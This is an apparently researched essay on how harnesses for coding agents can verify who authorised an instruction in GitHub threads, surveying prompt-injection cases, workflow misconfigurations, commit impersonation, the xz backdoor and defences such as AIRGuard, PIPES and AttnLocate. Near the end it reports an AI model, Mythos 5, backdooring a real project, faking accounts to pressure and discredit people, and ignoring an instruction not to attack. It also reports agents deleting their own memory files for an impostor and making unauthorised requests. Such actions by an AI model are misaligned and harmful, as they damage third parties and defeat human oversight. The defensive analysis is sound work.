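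The workflow's permissions were too broad. The job held secrets and, by default, posted a public summary of its work. It could also edit issues, including those written by maintainers. A stranger who gained control of that ability could change the text that a second, more powerful agent was about to read, so the two workflows were dangerous in the same repository even though each looked acceptable separately.

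RyotaK reported this to Anthropic on 17 January 2026. On 17 February, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent. This was a real attack, whereas RyotaK's and Jha's findings come from controlled demonstrations. The attack is evidence about how projects configure these agents, not about the permission lookup, which can't protect a project that has set the action to skip it. A project can also lose the check by accident if it chooses the simpler package that Anthropic publishes alongside the action, because that package has no permission check.

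Anthropic has since turned off the public summary by default, and the action now tries to remove secrets from the programs that Claude starts. Anthropic says this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, advises against using the setting at all.

An agent that must answer strangers therefore needs tight limits on its access and actions, as an agent that reads unfiltered threads does.

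### Tying the authorisation to a version of the text

Jha argues that approving a job also means deciding which inputs it may use. A harness can enforce this by tying each authorisation to one person, one event and one exact version of the text, and checking each item's author separately. Under this rule, a bot would need its own permission, a newer label couldn't move the cutoff, and a later edit couldn't enter under Mara's name.

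Let T be the time of the event that passed the trigger check. For each item i in the thread, let c(i) be the time its author posted it, and m(i) the time of the last edit, or c(i) if nobody has edited it. The snapshot that the run may use is

S = {i : c(i) ≤ T and m(i) ≤ T}

The harness then selects the items that the agent may treat as coming from someone with authority:

R = {i ∈ S : everyone who wrote or edited i has the required role}

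Mara's permission to start the run appears in neither definition. It determines whether the run happens at all.

Suppose she starts the agent at 10:00 and the required role is write permission:

| Comment | Posted | Last edited | In S | In R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara: keep the export format | 9:10 | Never | Yes | Yes |
| Theo: add the missing time zone | 9:25 | 10:03 | No | No |
| New account: change the release settings | 9:40 | Never | Yes | No |
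| Mara: leave the old test alone for now | 10:05 | Never | No | No |

The snapshot includes the impostor's comment because it was already there when Mara started the run. Only the separate author check keeps it out of R. The project decides what happens to a comment that is in S but not in R. The harness could hide it, as Copilot does, or pass it on as information that carries no authority.

The snapshot also excludes two comments that the agent could have used. Theo's was dropped because he corrected a typo at 10:03. If the harness had saved the whole thread at 10:00, it could give the agent his original wording instead. Mara's second comment is an instruction from a maintainer, but it arrived too late. She would have to stop the run and start another, which is inconvenient but makes it clear which instructions each run had.

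The exact version of code is easier to identify than the exact version of a conversation. Git, the system that stores a project's versions, gives every commit an identifier that depends on its contents, so a harness can name the version it authorised. The harness still has to check who wrote the files. OpenAI's security page warns that an AGENTS.md file in a pull request is untrusted input, and Anthropic's action restores the project's configuration from the branch the pull request would merge into, so that the pull request can't supply its own.

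Approvals during a run also need checks on who gave them and which text they cover. In Flutter's setup, the agent posts a plan and waits for a maintainer to approve it in a comment. The dispatch job then starts a second job that has permission to change the code, but doesn't pass along the plan or a reference to it. If the agent posted two plans, or someone edited one, the approval wouldn't show which text the maintainer accepted. The dispatch job also accepts approval from any member or collaborator, who may not have permission to make the change herself.

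### What the authorisation leaves open

A perfect snapshot would not have made the task in Jha's test safe. If the comment with the false approval value had been posted before the maintainer applied her label, the snapshot would have included it, and the agent could still have copied the value. The harness would also have needed a rule to accept approval values only from people entitled to give approval.

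A snapshot also doesn't record what Mara has read. It may include a comment that arrived while she was typing, or one in the middle of a thread she only skimmed. The harness could list the included comments for her to confirm. That might be worthwhile before a release, but if it happened on every run, she would probably start confirming without reading the list.

Her authority can also change while the agent is working. If the project removes her write permission at 10:10, the authorisation she gave at 10:00 was valid at the time, but it is doubtful whether the agent should still push code for her at 10:30. The harness could detect the change by checking her permission again just before the push. The project would still have to decide whether to cancel the work or let another maintainer take it over.

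## What a maintainer's comment may authorise

Suppose the harness has a fixed snapshot of the thread, has confirmed Mara's write permission with GitHub, and has checked that nobody has edited her comment. It still has to determine what the comment can authorise. Mara probably knows how the project builds its releases, but that gives her no authority over the passwords on the user's computer.

### Evidence and authority

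A verified role can be evidence that a statement is true, because a maintainer is likely to know how the build system works. It can also show that someone has the authority to decide a question, such as what the export format will be. People confuse these two uses because the same person often has both the knowledge and the authority.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that a source should be trusted only for particular decisions. In their example, a user lets an agent send a report to the contact at a partner organisation. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task. The user has already permitted sending the report to the contact, so the agent needs only good evidence of who that is, which the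 directory provides. Copying in Bob would go beyond that permission, so someone with the authority to extend it would have to approve.

Limiting a source to short answers doesn't remove the problem. If an agent asks whether a confidential draft has approval for release, a "yes" is enough for the agent to send the draft outside the company. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the system to check that whoever answers has the right to approve the release.

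A model can evaluate evidence well and still act without authorisation. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents received messages from other agents, some of which claimed authority. Across 60 matched sets of trials, no agent treated a statement as verified when the record needed to verify it was missing. But when a task required approval that nobody had given, the agents made the unauthorised request in all 60 cases, despite having judged the facts correctly. They did so with or without a claim of authority, so the test can't show whether such a claim makes this failure more likely.

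A model can't always tell from the text who has authority, however carefully it reads. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two writers who may each change certain parts of a shared file. If someone swaps their permissions, the finished file stays the same, but whether an agent may publish it changes. In the paper's experiment, models resolved all 32 cases when they had records of who had authority, and none without them.

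The records didn't always stop models from overstepping. In a second test, two models with such records proposed publishing in 9 of 16 cases where they lacked authority. When the researchers put the same facts into structured fields, the total fell to 6, but one model went from 8 unauthorised proposals to 0 while the other went from 1 to 6. A gate outside the model then checked the proposals against the records. It blocked all 6 unauthorised proposals and carried out all 12 valid ones.

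### Whose agent it is

If the project runs the agent in its own workflows, the project is the operator and can make its maintainers principals. Mara's comment can then be an instruction the agent should follow, within limits the project sets. But the user who wants the date bug fixed may be an outside contributor running the agent on her own laptop, where she keeps her own files. In that case, Mara decides what the project will accept but has no authority over what the agent does on the contributor's laptop.

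Many projects set terms for contributions by agents. One of the sample policies collected by Scientific Python bars autonomous agents and includes a request that people open an issue before submitting AI-generated work. Nesbitt (2026) wrote a tongue-in-cheek standard under which an agent must keep its changes within the stated scope and address the substance of a maintainer's request. A user's agent has good reason to follow such terms, since the project can reject the user's work if the agent doesn't.

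Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes a maintainer who added a note to a project's contribution guide asking automated agents to put a marker in the titles of their pull requests. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the marker. The maintainer was entitled to ask for this, and the agents were right to comply, because the request affected only the form of a contribution. But the agents would have been wrong to rely on the maintainer's promise, in the same note, of a faster merge, because the maintainer then used the marker to give priority to pull requests written by people.

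In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, went beyond setting terms and released a version whose test output told coding agents to delete code that used the library. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), a person watching a terminal wouldn't see the instruction, but an agent that captured the output would. TechSpot called it a textbook example of prompt injection. An authorship check would have found nothing wrong, because the real maintainer wrote the change and released it in the normal way.

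The release notes also strongly discouraged people from using the new version with coding agents. A maintainer is entitled to say that about his own library, and users can respond by choosing another one, but he had no such right over the code on a user's machine.

A maintainer's authority has limits, even in the project's own automation. Mara's Write role lets her merge a fix, but that role alone doesn't entitle her to decide who receives the project's release credentials.

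### How far an agent should defer

There is a good case for even an outsider's agent to defer to maintainers on anything that concerns the project. Mara may know that other programs depend on the export format, which the agent can't learn from the code. Maintainers also know the habits expected of contributors. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how the AutoGPT project wrote better guidelines and a wiki, found that agents didn't read them, and moved its rules into files that agents do read. And a user who asks for a fix to Mara's project presumably wants one that Mara will merge. Companies' published rules already recognise this kind of implied delegation.

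The opposing view is that everything in the thread is only information. *PROVISO* (2026) turns this view into a rule for checking actions, with the user's initial request as the only source of authority. Other text may supply data that the request needs, such as a file name, but it may not add an action or broaden one. An action passes the check if the request would still justify it had the agent never seen the untrusted instructions.

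*SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies a similar rule to what an agent remembers. Text from outside counts only as description until a principal endorses it in their own words. The channel a text arrives through determines its authority, and an attacker can't alter the record of that channel, so rewording or repeating the text doesn't give it more authority. This is an advantage over any role-based scheme, because someone who takes over Mara's account gains no authority over the user's agent.

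But the strict rule has the same problem with "address the review comments" as hierarchy training does. Taken alone, that request doesn't justify renaming a function when Mara asks for it. If the request covers whatever the comments ask for, the rule must also limit which comments the agent may follow.

Experiments also show that ignoring outside instructions can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks, 20 of them in a GitHub setting, that an agent can't complete without following a helpful instruction from a third party. They tested ten defences, and almost all either let too many attacks succeed or blocked too much legitimate work. Some of the filters that look for injected instructions blocked so many helpful ones that the agents completed almost no tasks.

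The arguments for deferring to a maintainer justify only limited authority. Mara's knowledge makes her a good source of information, and the project's norms govern what contributors send it, but neither gives her control of someone else's computer. Implied delegation gives her some control, but only within the user's purpose. For example, a user's request to fix dates doesn't imply that Mara may look through the user's email.

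The best answer is probably for the user to delegate limited authority in advance. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that lets an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions. A user could likewise let the maintainers' review comments direct edits and test runs in one repository, and nothing else. Mara's comment could then authorise a change of name because the user had already agreed to let maintainers direct such edits.

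The delegation should also specify which parts of an action a comment can determine. Under the rule in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), authority over one field of an action doesn't extend to another. If the user lets Mara choose a library's version, for example, Mara can't also choose the address the agent downloads it from.

### AIRGuard: a record of what the agent may do

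*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and keeps a record of the agent's authority. The right-hand column shows how a harness might fill in that record for the date fix.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who granted the authority | The user |
| Subject | Who or what received it | This run of the agent |
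| Scope | The targets it covers | The date parser and its tests |
| Expiry | When it ends | When the agent opens the pull request |
| Allowed actions | The kinds of action it permits | Read, edit and run tests |
| Default guard | What to do about anything else | Ask the user |

An agent's authority must come from a source the system already trusts, such as the user or an organisation's policy. AIRGuard rejects an issuer of authority that appears only in a web page or tool result, so Mara can't grant the agent authority by writing a comment. Each step of a task may narrow the agent's authority but not widen it.

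When the agent proposes an action, AIRGuard identifies the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the text that most directly prompted it. It then checks whether the record covers the action and, if the action is sensitive, estimates the risk. Depending on the result, it may allow, log, inspect, isolate or block the action, or ask the user. A low risk estimate can't make up for missing authority. AIRGuard also keeps a history, so it can react when an agent reads a secret and then contacts an outside server.

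The new account's request about the release settings would fail because those settings are outside the scope. AIRGuard wouldn't need to detect that the commenter was an impostor.

The researchers ran two tests. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, which use things like malicious instruction files and helper scripts, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as coding, finance and law. Each cell gives the percentage without AIRGuard, then with it.

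| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 → 3.3 | 88 → 84 |
| AgentTrap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 88 → 84 |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2 → 8.8 | 94 → 90 |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7 → 9.9 | 94 → 94 |
| DTAP-150 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 → 6 | 94 → 76 |
| DTAP-150 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 → 1 | 90 → 72 |
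| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.4-mini | 22 → 4 | 86 → 75 |
| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.3-codex | 27 → 3 | 90 → 78 |

AIRGuard is clearly worth using on AgentTrap. On DTAP-150, it stopped 6 of every 100 attacks on Sonnet but lost 9 of the 50 harmless tasks, which many users would consider a poor trade-off. A judging model found clearly excessive caution in 18% of the harmless tasks for both Claude models.

The researchers also put AIRGuard's policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it. Attack success on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%, and task completion stayed at 86%. Enforcement therefore accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks and all of the drop in task completion.

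In some of the cases Qin and colleagues describe, AIRGuard stopped a malicious helper script because the agent had no authority to run programs. A coding agent needs that authority to test its work, so the record of its authority would have to list the programs it may run. The record must also keep this detail when another system uses it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the agent has permission to send one summary to Alice, but the credential records only a general permission to send email. The mail service could then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. A record containing only "approved by a maintainer" also leaves out what was approved.

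### PIPES: limits on what each source may supply

An attacker can also change the facts an agent relies on without changing the requested action. In an example from *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant uses the descriptive tags on its own listing to claim a better rating from the platform, and the agent orders from it, which appears to be what the user asked for. But a restaurant has no authority to supply the platform's ratings, even if the rating it gives is true.

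PIPES looks for claims of this sort before the agent reads a tool's response. It divides the response into units that each have one source, such as a single issue comment, and has a language model check two things:

- whether the unit contains the kind of information the agent should expect there, given the task so far
- whether the unit contradicts a more trusted source

PIPES does not treat a low-ranking author as a violation in itself, which is its main difference from a filter that removes text by its author's level. Theo's diagnosis should pass, because people normally use issue comments to diagnose bugs. The new account's claim to be Mara should fail if the harness also supplies GitHub's record of who wrote the comment. PIPES might also have caught the false approval value in Jha's test, since a person who can't approve a change shouldn't supply its approval.

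In the tests, the attacker controlled one part of one response, had ten attempts, and could see the agent's and the defence's reasoning after each failure. On average across six sets of tasks, PIPES reduced attack success from 84.7% to 2.3% for the model Gemma 4 31B and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Task completion rose by 1.9 percentage points with Gemma, to 92.5%, and by 2.5 points with Luna, to 86.5%.

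Three of the six sets came from AgentDyn, including its GitHub tasks. The results for those tasks, in percentages, were:

| Defence | Attacks on Gemma | Tasks completed by Gemma | Attacks on Luna | Tasks completed by Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 95 | 10 | 100 |
| Model that reviews each action | 5 | 70 | 0 | 75 |
| DRIFT | 0 | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| PIPES | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 |

With only 20 GitHub tasks, a difference of five points is a single task. The reviewing model's loss of 25 points with both agents is harder to dismiss. Its instructions were to deny any action prompted by a directive in a tool's response, which is close to treating the whole thread as information only. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan with minimal permissions, had a similar loss.

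PIPES doesn't check whether a statement is true. If Mara gives the wrong build command by mistake, PIPES would probably let it through, because build commands are the sort of thing a maintainer supplies. In these tests, PIPES also removed a whole unit if any part of it broke the rules, so the agent could lose Theo's entire diagnosis because of one misplaced sentence. Kariyappa and colleagues say a deployment could attach a warning to the text instead, but they haven't tested that option.

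### AttnLocate: comparing the source with the action

To apply different limits to different commenters, the harness has to know whose comment led to an action. In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find this out from the model's attention weights, which help determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Their system, AttnLocate, combines the weights from many layers of the model. A small trained network then marks the passage, if any, that guided a tool call.

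AttnLocate looks up who provided the passage. If Π(p) is the authority of provider p, and R(y) is the minimum authority that action y requires, it flags the action when

Π(p) < R(y)

The same comment could therefore be enough to make the agent open a file but not to make it change the release settings.

Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on agents built from open-weight models, with attacks hidden in tool descriptions or tool results. On average, it detected 93.4% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the other cases. They don't report how many attacks would still succeed, or how many tasks the agents would complete, if a harness blocked every flagged action. The results therefore can't be compared directly with those for AIRGuard or PIPES.

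Long threads would be a problem for AttnLocate, whose detection fell from 97.2% for inputs of up to 256 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to 85.7% for those above 2,048. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the company running the model has but most of its customers don't.

The researchers could change which sources had authority without retraining AttnLocate. It detected 94.9% of attacks when only system and user instructions were authorised, 92.7% when tool descriptions were added, and 90.9% when tool results were added as well. But these policies set authority by type of source, not by person. If a whole thread arrives as one tool result, the harness would have to mark each comment's author before AttnLocate could distinguish Mara's comments from the new account's.

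### Three authors and four requests

Suppose the user is an outside contributor, her agent runs on her laptop, and she has let maintainers' comments guide edits to the project's code. Mara, Theo and the new account each make the same four requests. The agent should respond roughly as follows:

| Request | Mara | Theo | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a certain naming convention | Follow it | Follow it if the existing code does | Follow it if the existing code does |
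| Run a step to reproduce the bug | Inspect it, then run it in a sandbox | Inspect it, then run it in a sandbox | Inspect it, then run it in a sandbox |
| Add a new dependency (another package the program needs) | Count this as evidence that the project would accept it, and ask the user before installing it | Report it as a suggestion | Report it as a suggestion |
| Send a secret elsewhere | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

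The author makes no difference to the second and fourth requests. Whether a reproduction step shows the bug doesn't depend on who suggested it, and the sandbox has to be safe enough for a stranger's code because even Mara could pass on a harmful file by mistake. The secret belongs to the user, so none of the three commenters can authorise its release.

Who wrote the comment matters most for the request to add a dependency. Mara can speak for the project, so her comment saves the user from preparing a change that the project would reject. But installing a package runs someone else's code on the user's laptop, so the user should decide whether to allow it. In the project's own automation, Mara's request could be enough by itself if the project lets people with write permission add dependencies.

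If the harness gave each author one overall rank and used the same cutoff for every request, it would get some of these answers wrong. Suppose Mara has rank 3, Theo 2 and the new account 1. The cutoff must be 1 or lower for the harness to accept the new account's reproduction step, but above 3 for it to refuse Mara's request for the secret.

A separate cutoff for each action, as in AttnLocate, solves that problem but not every other one. Let a(x) be a person's overall rank and r(d) the rank needed to make decision d. Mara can decide which export format the project accepts and the user can't, so

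a(Mara) ≥ r(format) > a(user)

The user can decide who receives her password and Mara can't, so

a(user) ≥ r(password) > a(Mara)

The first line puts Mara above the user and the second reverses the order, so no choice of numbers can satisfy both. The harness needs a separate ranking for each kind of decision, or simply a list of who may make it.

The agent also needs a separate ranking for evidence. Theo has traced the bug through the code, so the agent should start with his explanation of the cause even if Mara suspects something else. If his fix would change the export format, the agent still needs Mara's agreement before it can expect the project to accept the change.

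## How easily each signal can be forged, bought or earned

Letting Mara decide the export format makes sense if the account is hers, she was the one using it, and she got her role honestly. An attacker can fake any of these conditions, but some take far longer to fake than others. Claiming to be Mara takes a few seconds. The attacker who put a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program, spent more than two years on the attack, much of that time earning a maintainer's role.

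### Four ways to get a false signal

An attacker who wants the agent to treat his comment as a maintainer's can forge the signal, as the new account's owner does by claiming to be Mara. GitHub's record contradicts the claim, so a harness that reads the record will catch it.

He can take over Mara's account, for instance by tricking her into giving him her password. GitHub's record of the account's role is still correct, but he is now the one using the account. The harness can't detect this by looking up Mara's role again, because it will get the same answer.

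An attacker can buy an account. Its age and history are real, but somebody else built them up. A buyer has an advantage over a thief, because the previous owner has no reason to complain.

An attacker can also earn a role in bad faith. If Theo's merged fix was the first step in a plan to attack the project, every record GitHub has about him is still accurate, but the project misjudged his intentions.

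Reading the right record stops most forgery, but not the use of a stolen, bought or dishonestly earned account. A project can guard against these only by making the role harder to get or by limiting what an agent will do for whoever holds it.

| Signal | Who or what sets it | What a false one costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in a comment | The commenter | One sentence |
| Imitation of the harness's trust tag | The commenter | One line, if the commenter can guess the format |
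| Display name | The account's holder | A change of settings |
| Commit author name and email | Whoever makes the commit | A change of settings |
| Signed commit | The holder of a key; GitHub checks the signature | Control of the key, or of an account that can register a new one |
| Contribution history | GitHub, partly from emails and dates that the author typed | Very little for a false entry, some work for a real one |
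| Account age | GitHub | Waiting, or the price of an old account |
| CONTRIBUTOR association | GitHub, from past commits | One accepted change |
| MEMBER or COLLABORATOR association | GitHub, from a membership or invitation | A stolen account, or enough trust to get invited |
| Write permission | GitHub, from a role the project gave | A stolen account, or usually months or years of work |
| Label or reaction | GitHub, from a click by someone with the right to apply it | Misleading one such person, or taking over that person's account |

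The attacker writes the first four signals himself, so a model can't verify them by reading them. This matters most for claims and imitation tags, because claimed rank influences models fairly easily.

A harness can make its tags harder to imitate by taking a snapshot of the thread before the run, then choosing a random string and putting it in each tag. No commenter could have known the string when writing. But the model still has to notice that a false tag lacks it, so for anything serious the harness should check the author's role in code.

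### Names on commits

GitHub shows an author for both commits and comments, but the commit author is much less reliable. A commenter has to log in, and GitHub records the account they used. For a commit, Git takes the name and email address from settings on the committer's computer, and the committer can set these to anything. GitHub then links the commit to whichever account has that email address.

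*GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines, field by field, a commit that carries the name of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, and the date 9 January 2026. Rauch didn't make it. The name, email, date and message are all free text, and the picture beside them depends on the email. Only the commit's identifier is reliable, and it doesn't prove that the commit belongs to the project. GitHub also shows commits from copies of a repository under the original's web address, so this one appears under the address of a well-known repository that never merged it.

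GitHub's own data about this commit includes an author entry with Rauch's account name and numeric ID. A harness could mistake this entry for a verified identity, but GitHub found the account by looking up an email address that the impostor had typed, so it is still a claimed role. To identify who proposed a change, a harness should look up the account that opened the pull request.

In April 2026, Manifold Security forged a trusted developer's name and email on a malicious commit, and an automated code reviewer that used Claude approved it, according to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*. But the researchers had configured the workflow to approve requests from "recognized industry legends", so the test gives little evidence of how much Claude would trust a famous name without that instruction.

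The instruction was bad because it treated the name on a commit as proof of identity and fame as permission. Even the real developer might have had no role in the project. If the workflow had checked the permission of the account behind the request, the false name would have made no difference.

Manifold argues that a human reviewer might have questioned an unusual change, whereas false credentials can fool a model consistently. The point about consistency seems right, since an attacker who discovers that a model trusts certain credentials can exploit this repeatedly. But people also overlook false names. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Pushing the Code?*, interviewed 17 open-source contributors and found that most knew little about impersonation on GitHub until they saw it demonstrated. They also examined 12.5 million commits, where impersonation was hard to detect because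 GitHub treats it the same way as normal collaboration.

A commit's author can legitimately differ from the account that uploads it, because maintainers often add other people's patches to a project and bots push code that people wrote. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, by Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, compares the author, the committer (who adds the change to the project's history) and the pusher (who uploads it) for 437,211 commits from 2024. GitHub authenticates only the pusher. The same account had all three roles in only 30.1% of the commits.

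The researchers also report that attackers could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of projects. The summary gives this figure beside a sample of 50,328 important projects, but it comes from the 7,546 for which the researchers could collect upload records. It is the share with at least one commit where the roles differed, a difference that is usually harmless. In those projects, a mismatch alone wouldn't reveal a forged commit, but an outsider would still need someone to merge it.

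### Borrowed histories and missing signatures

An attacker can also take credit for someone else's old work. At the time of Holtgrave and colleagues' study, GitHub let users add an email address to their account without proving they owned it. If no other account had the address, GitHub credited them with every commit that listed it. GitHub knew about this and said its support staff could settle disputes.

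The researchers report that 573,043 addresses are open to such claims. That seems too high, because it is also the number of valid addresses they found in all the commits, and they report that 71.0% of committers' addresses already had a GitHub account. Subtracting those leaves at most about 325,000, which is still a large number. They also found 4,107 email domains that nobody had registered. Anyone who registers one of these domains controls its addresses, and can then verify them with GitHub and sign new commits under the old identity.

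If GitHub uses email addresses to match past commits to accounts, a stranger who claimed an old address used in those commits might move up from NONE to CONTRIBUTOR and pass an integrity filter set to "unapproved". A project can test this with its own accounts before it relies on the CONTRIBUTOR label. MEMBER and COLLABORATOR don't have this weakness, because neither depends on commits.

A commit's author also sets its date, so an account opened this morning can display commits dated 2020. To measure how long someone has been active, a harness should use dates that GitHub recorded itself, such as when the account opened a pull request or when a maintainer merged it.

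Signing commits is the usual remedy for false names. The committer signs with a private key, and GitHub displays a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key registered to the account. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* points out that this check doesn't show whether the key was stolen or whether it belongs to the right person. An attacker who has taken over Mara's account might register his own key. To detect that, the harness would need its own copy of the key she used before.

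The larger problem is that few people sign their commits. In Holtgrave and colleagues' sample, 95.4% of committers had never signed a commit, 2.0% had signed all of theirs, and 72.1% of projects had no signed commits. If Mara signs half her commits, an unsigned one in her name is almost no evidence of forgery. A missing signature is useful evidence only if she always signs or the project requires signing.

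### A copied name in a group chat

Chat platforms have the same gap between the name people see and the account behind it. Discord users can change their display name whenever they like, but their user ID stays the same. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes an agent that relied on the display name instead of the user ID. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email, Discord accounts and control of their own virtual computers.

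One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to Chris and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the researcher as its owner, mostly because of the name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files that stored its memory and settings when instructed to, and the researcher renamed it and reassigned administrative access.

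This is one case, so we can't infer from it how often agents make the mistake. The cause is clear enough, though. The researcher had the same user ID in both channels, and Ash had shown that it could compare IDs, but the information that carried over to the new channel didn't include which ID belonged to Chris.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's system instructions. A safer design would have the harness compare the requester's ID with the owner's before allowing any shutdown or deletion request. The check would then work in every channel, even if the model didn't make it.

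Verifying who wrote an instruction gets harder when an agent works across several platforms. If Mara writes on GitHub, in a group chat and by email, the harness needs a table that links her three accounts. Anyone who can edit that table can impersonate her to the agent, so the right to edit it is as valuable as her password.

Another researcher got control of Ash without impersonating anyone. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added more rules, which Ash followed, even removing people from the server. Ash treated the rules as its own because it had saved the link, although a non-owner was now writing them. A maintainer's endorsement has the same weakness if it still applies after the text is edited, so the harness should tie it to one version of the text.

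### Accounts that change hands

In September 2025, an attacker took over the account of Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most widely used JavaScript packages. Junon had received an email that posed as a message from npm, the registry that distributes the packages, and asked him to update his login security. The attacker then published malicious versions of 18 packages. Together, those packages had more than two billion downloads a week, according to Aikido, the security company that raised the alarm.

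That was an npm account, but the same could happen to Mara's account on GitHub. Every check on her role would still pass. The only clues would be in the account's behaviour, such as a request Mara wouldn't normally make. If the real Mara sent a message saying that someone had locked her out, it might come from a brand-new account.

An attacker can also get a project's powers without taking over a person's account. In February 2026, a bot called hackerbot-claw attacked the automated workflows of seven targets and ran its own code in five of them. The worst affected was Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to daily.dev, the attacker deleted 178 of Trivy's releases, which an outsider has no permission to do. The workflows had trusted metadata that the author writes, such as branch names and file names. An agent that trusted everything the project's own automation posted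 would therefore have trusted the attacker.

Throwaway accounts are easy to create. HEAL Security describes an attacker who used six GitHub accounts in succession in the spring of 2026 to open more than 500 malicious pull requests. A list of blocked users does little against such an attacker, because each account is added only after the attacker has used it.

The trade in accounts can be large. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas et al., 2013) tracked 27 sellers of Twitter accounts for ten months. In the months when they were active, they appeared to have supplied 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. GitHub users give stars to repositories they like, and these can be faked too. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* found that fake star campaigns surged in 2024 and that most of them promoted short-lived repositories containing malware.

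These markets sell in bulk, and most of what they sell has no role in any particular project. Someone who wants Mara's permissions has to get them from Mara or another maintainer. A maintainer who is tired of a project might sell it or give it to the first person who offers to help, and a harness would not be able to distinguish a sale from an honest handover.

### The xz backdoor

In late 2021, an account named Jia Tan started sending useful patches to xz, a project run by one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, other accounts with almost no history complained about Collin's slow progress and urged him to share the work. Many investigators believe that the attacker behind Jia Tan also controlled these accounts. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker access to a large number of servers.

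No check on author metadata would have stopped the xz backdoor, because the project had given Jia Tan the right to merge changes and publish releases. An agent that relied on such checks would have let the account trigger it, ranked the account's comments highest, and treated its merged code as the most trustworthy text available. Holtgrave and colleagues cite xz as a case in which trust determined who got a project's roles and access rights.

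The person who caught the problem would have ranked much lower. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on a different program, noticed in March 2024 that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He had no role in the project, so an agent set to read only "approved" items wouldn't have seen his findings if he had posted them as an issue.

A limit on how much any one maintainer can do alone would have helped. If a release needs a second person's approval, a dishonest maintainer has to deceive or recruit someone else. That is hard for a project with one tired volunteer, but an agent shouldn't make the second approval easier to skip. If Mara can get the agent to approve her own change, she is the only person who has reviewed it, even if the page lists other names.

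### Fake accounts made by a model

In July 2026, an AI model used some of the same methods without being told to. The *Incident Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes a hacking exercise given to seven models. The models had internet access, and their developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted.

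In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, and that the agent used a separate account to discredit Demir. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

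AISI stresses that the conditions were unusual and there were few events. It couldn't be sure when the model understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) later replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, the model still continued the attack in every sample they observed. When asked separately, it usually said the attack would harm someone. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

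Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated partly because the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human developer who uses Claude would have one too. The model was guessing someone's identity from circumstantial evidence, and it made the guess that suited its task. An agent that has to judge whether the third commenter is really Mara could make the same kind of mistake.

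The incident means that several accounts on a project may belong to one agent. Geng and colleagues found that models tended to follow an instruction attributed to a majority, and a handful of fake accounts can look like a majority. A harness can avoid this by using roles and ignoring how many accounts agree, so that ten accounts without a role have no more authority than one.

Several authors can also use the same account. During the test, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI says that later agents found and used them. If those accounts had gained a good reputation, the agents that took them over would have inherited it.

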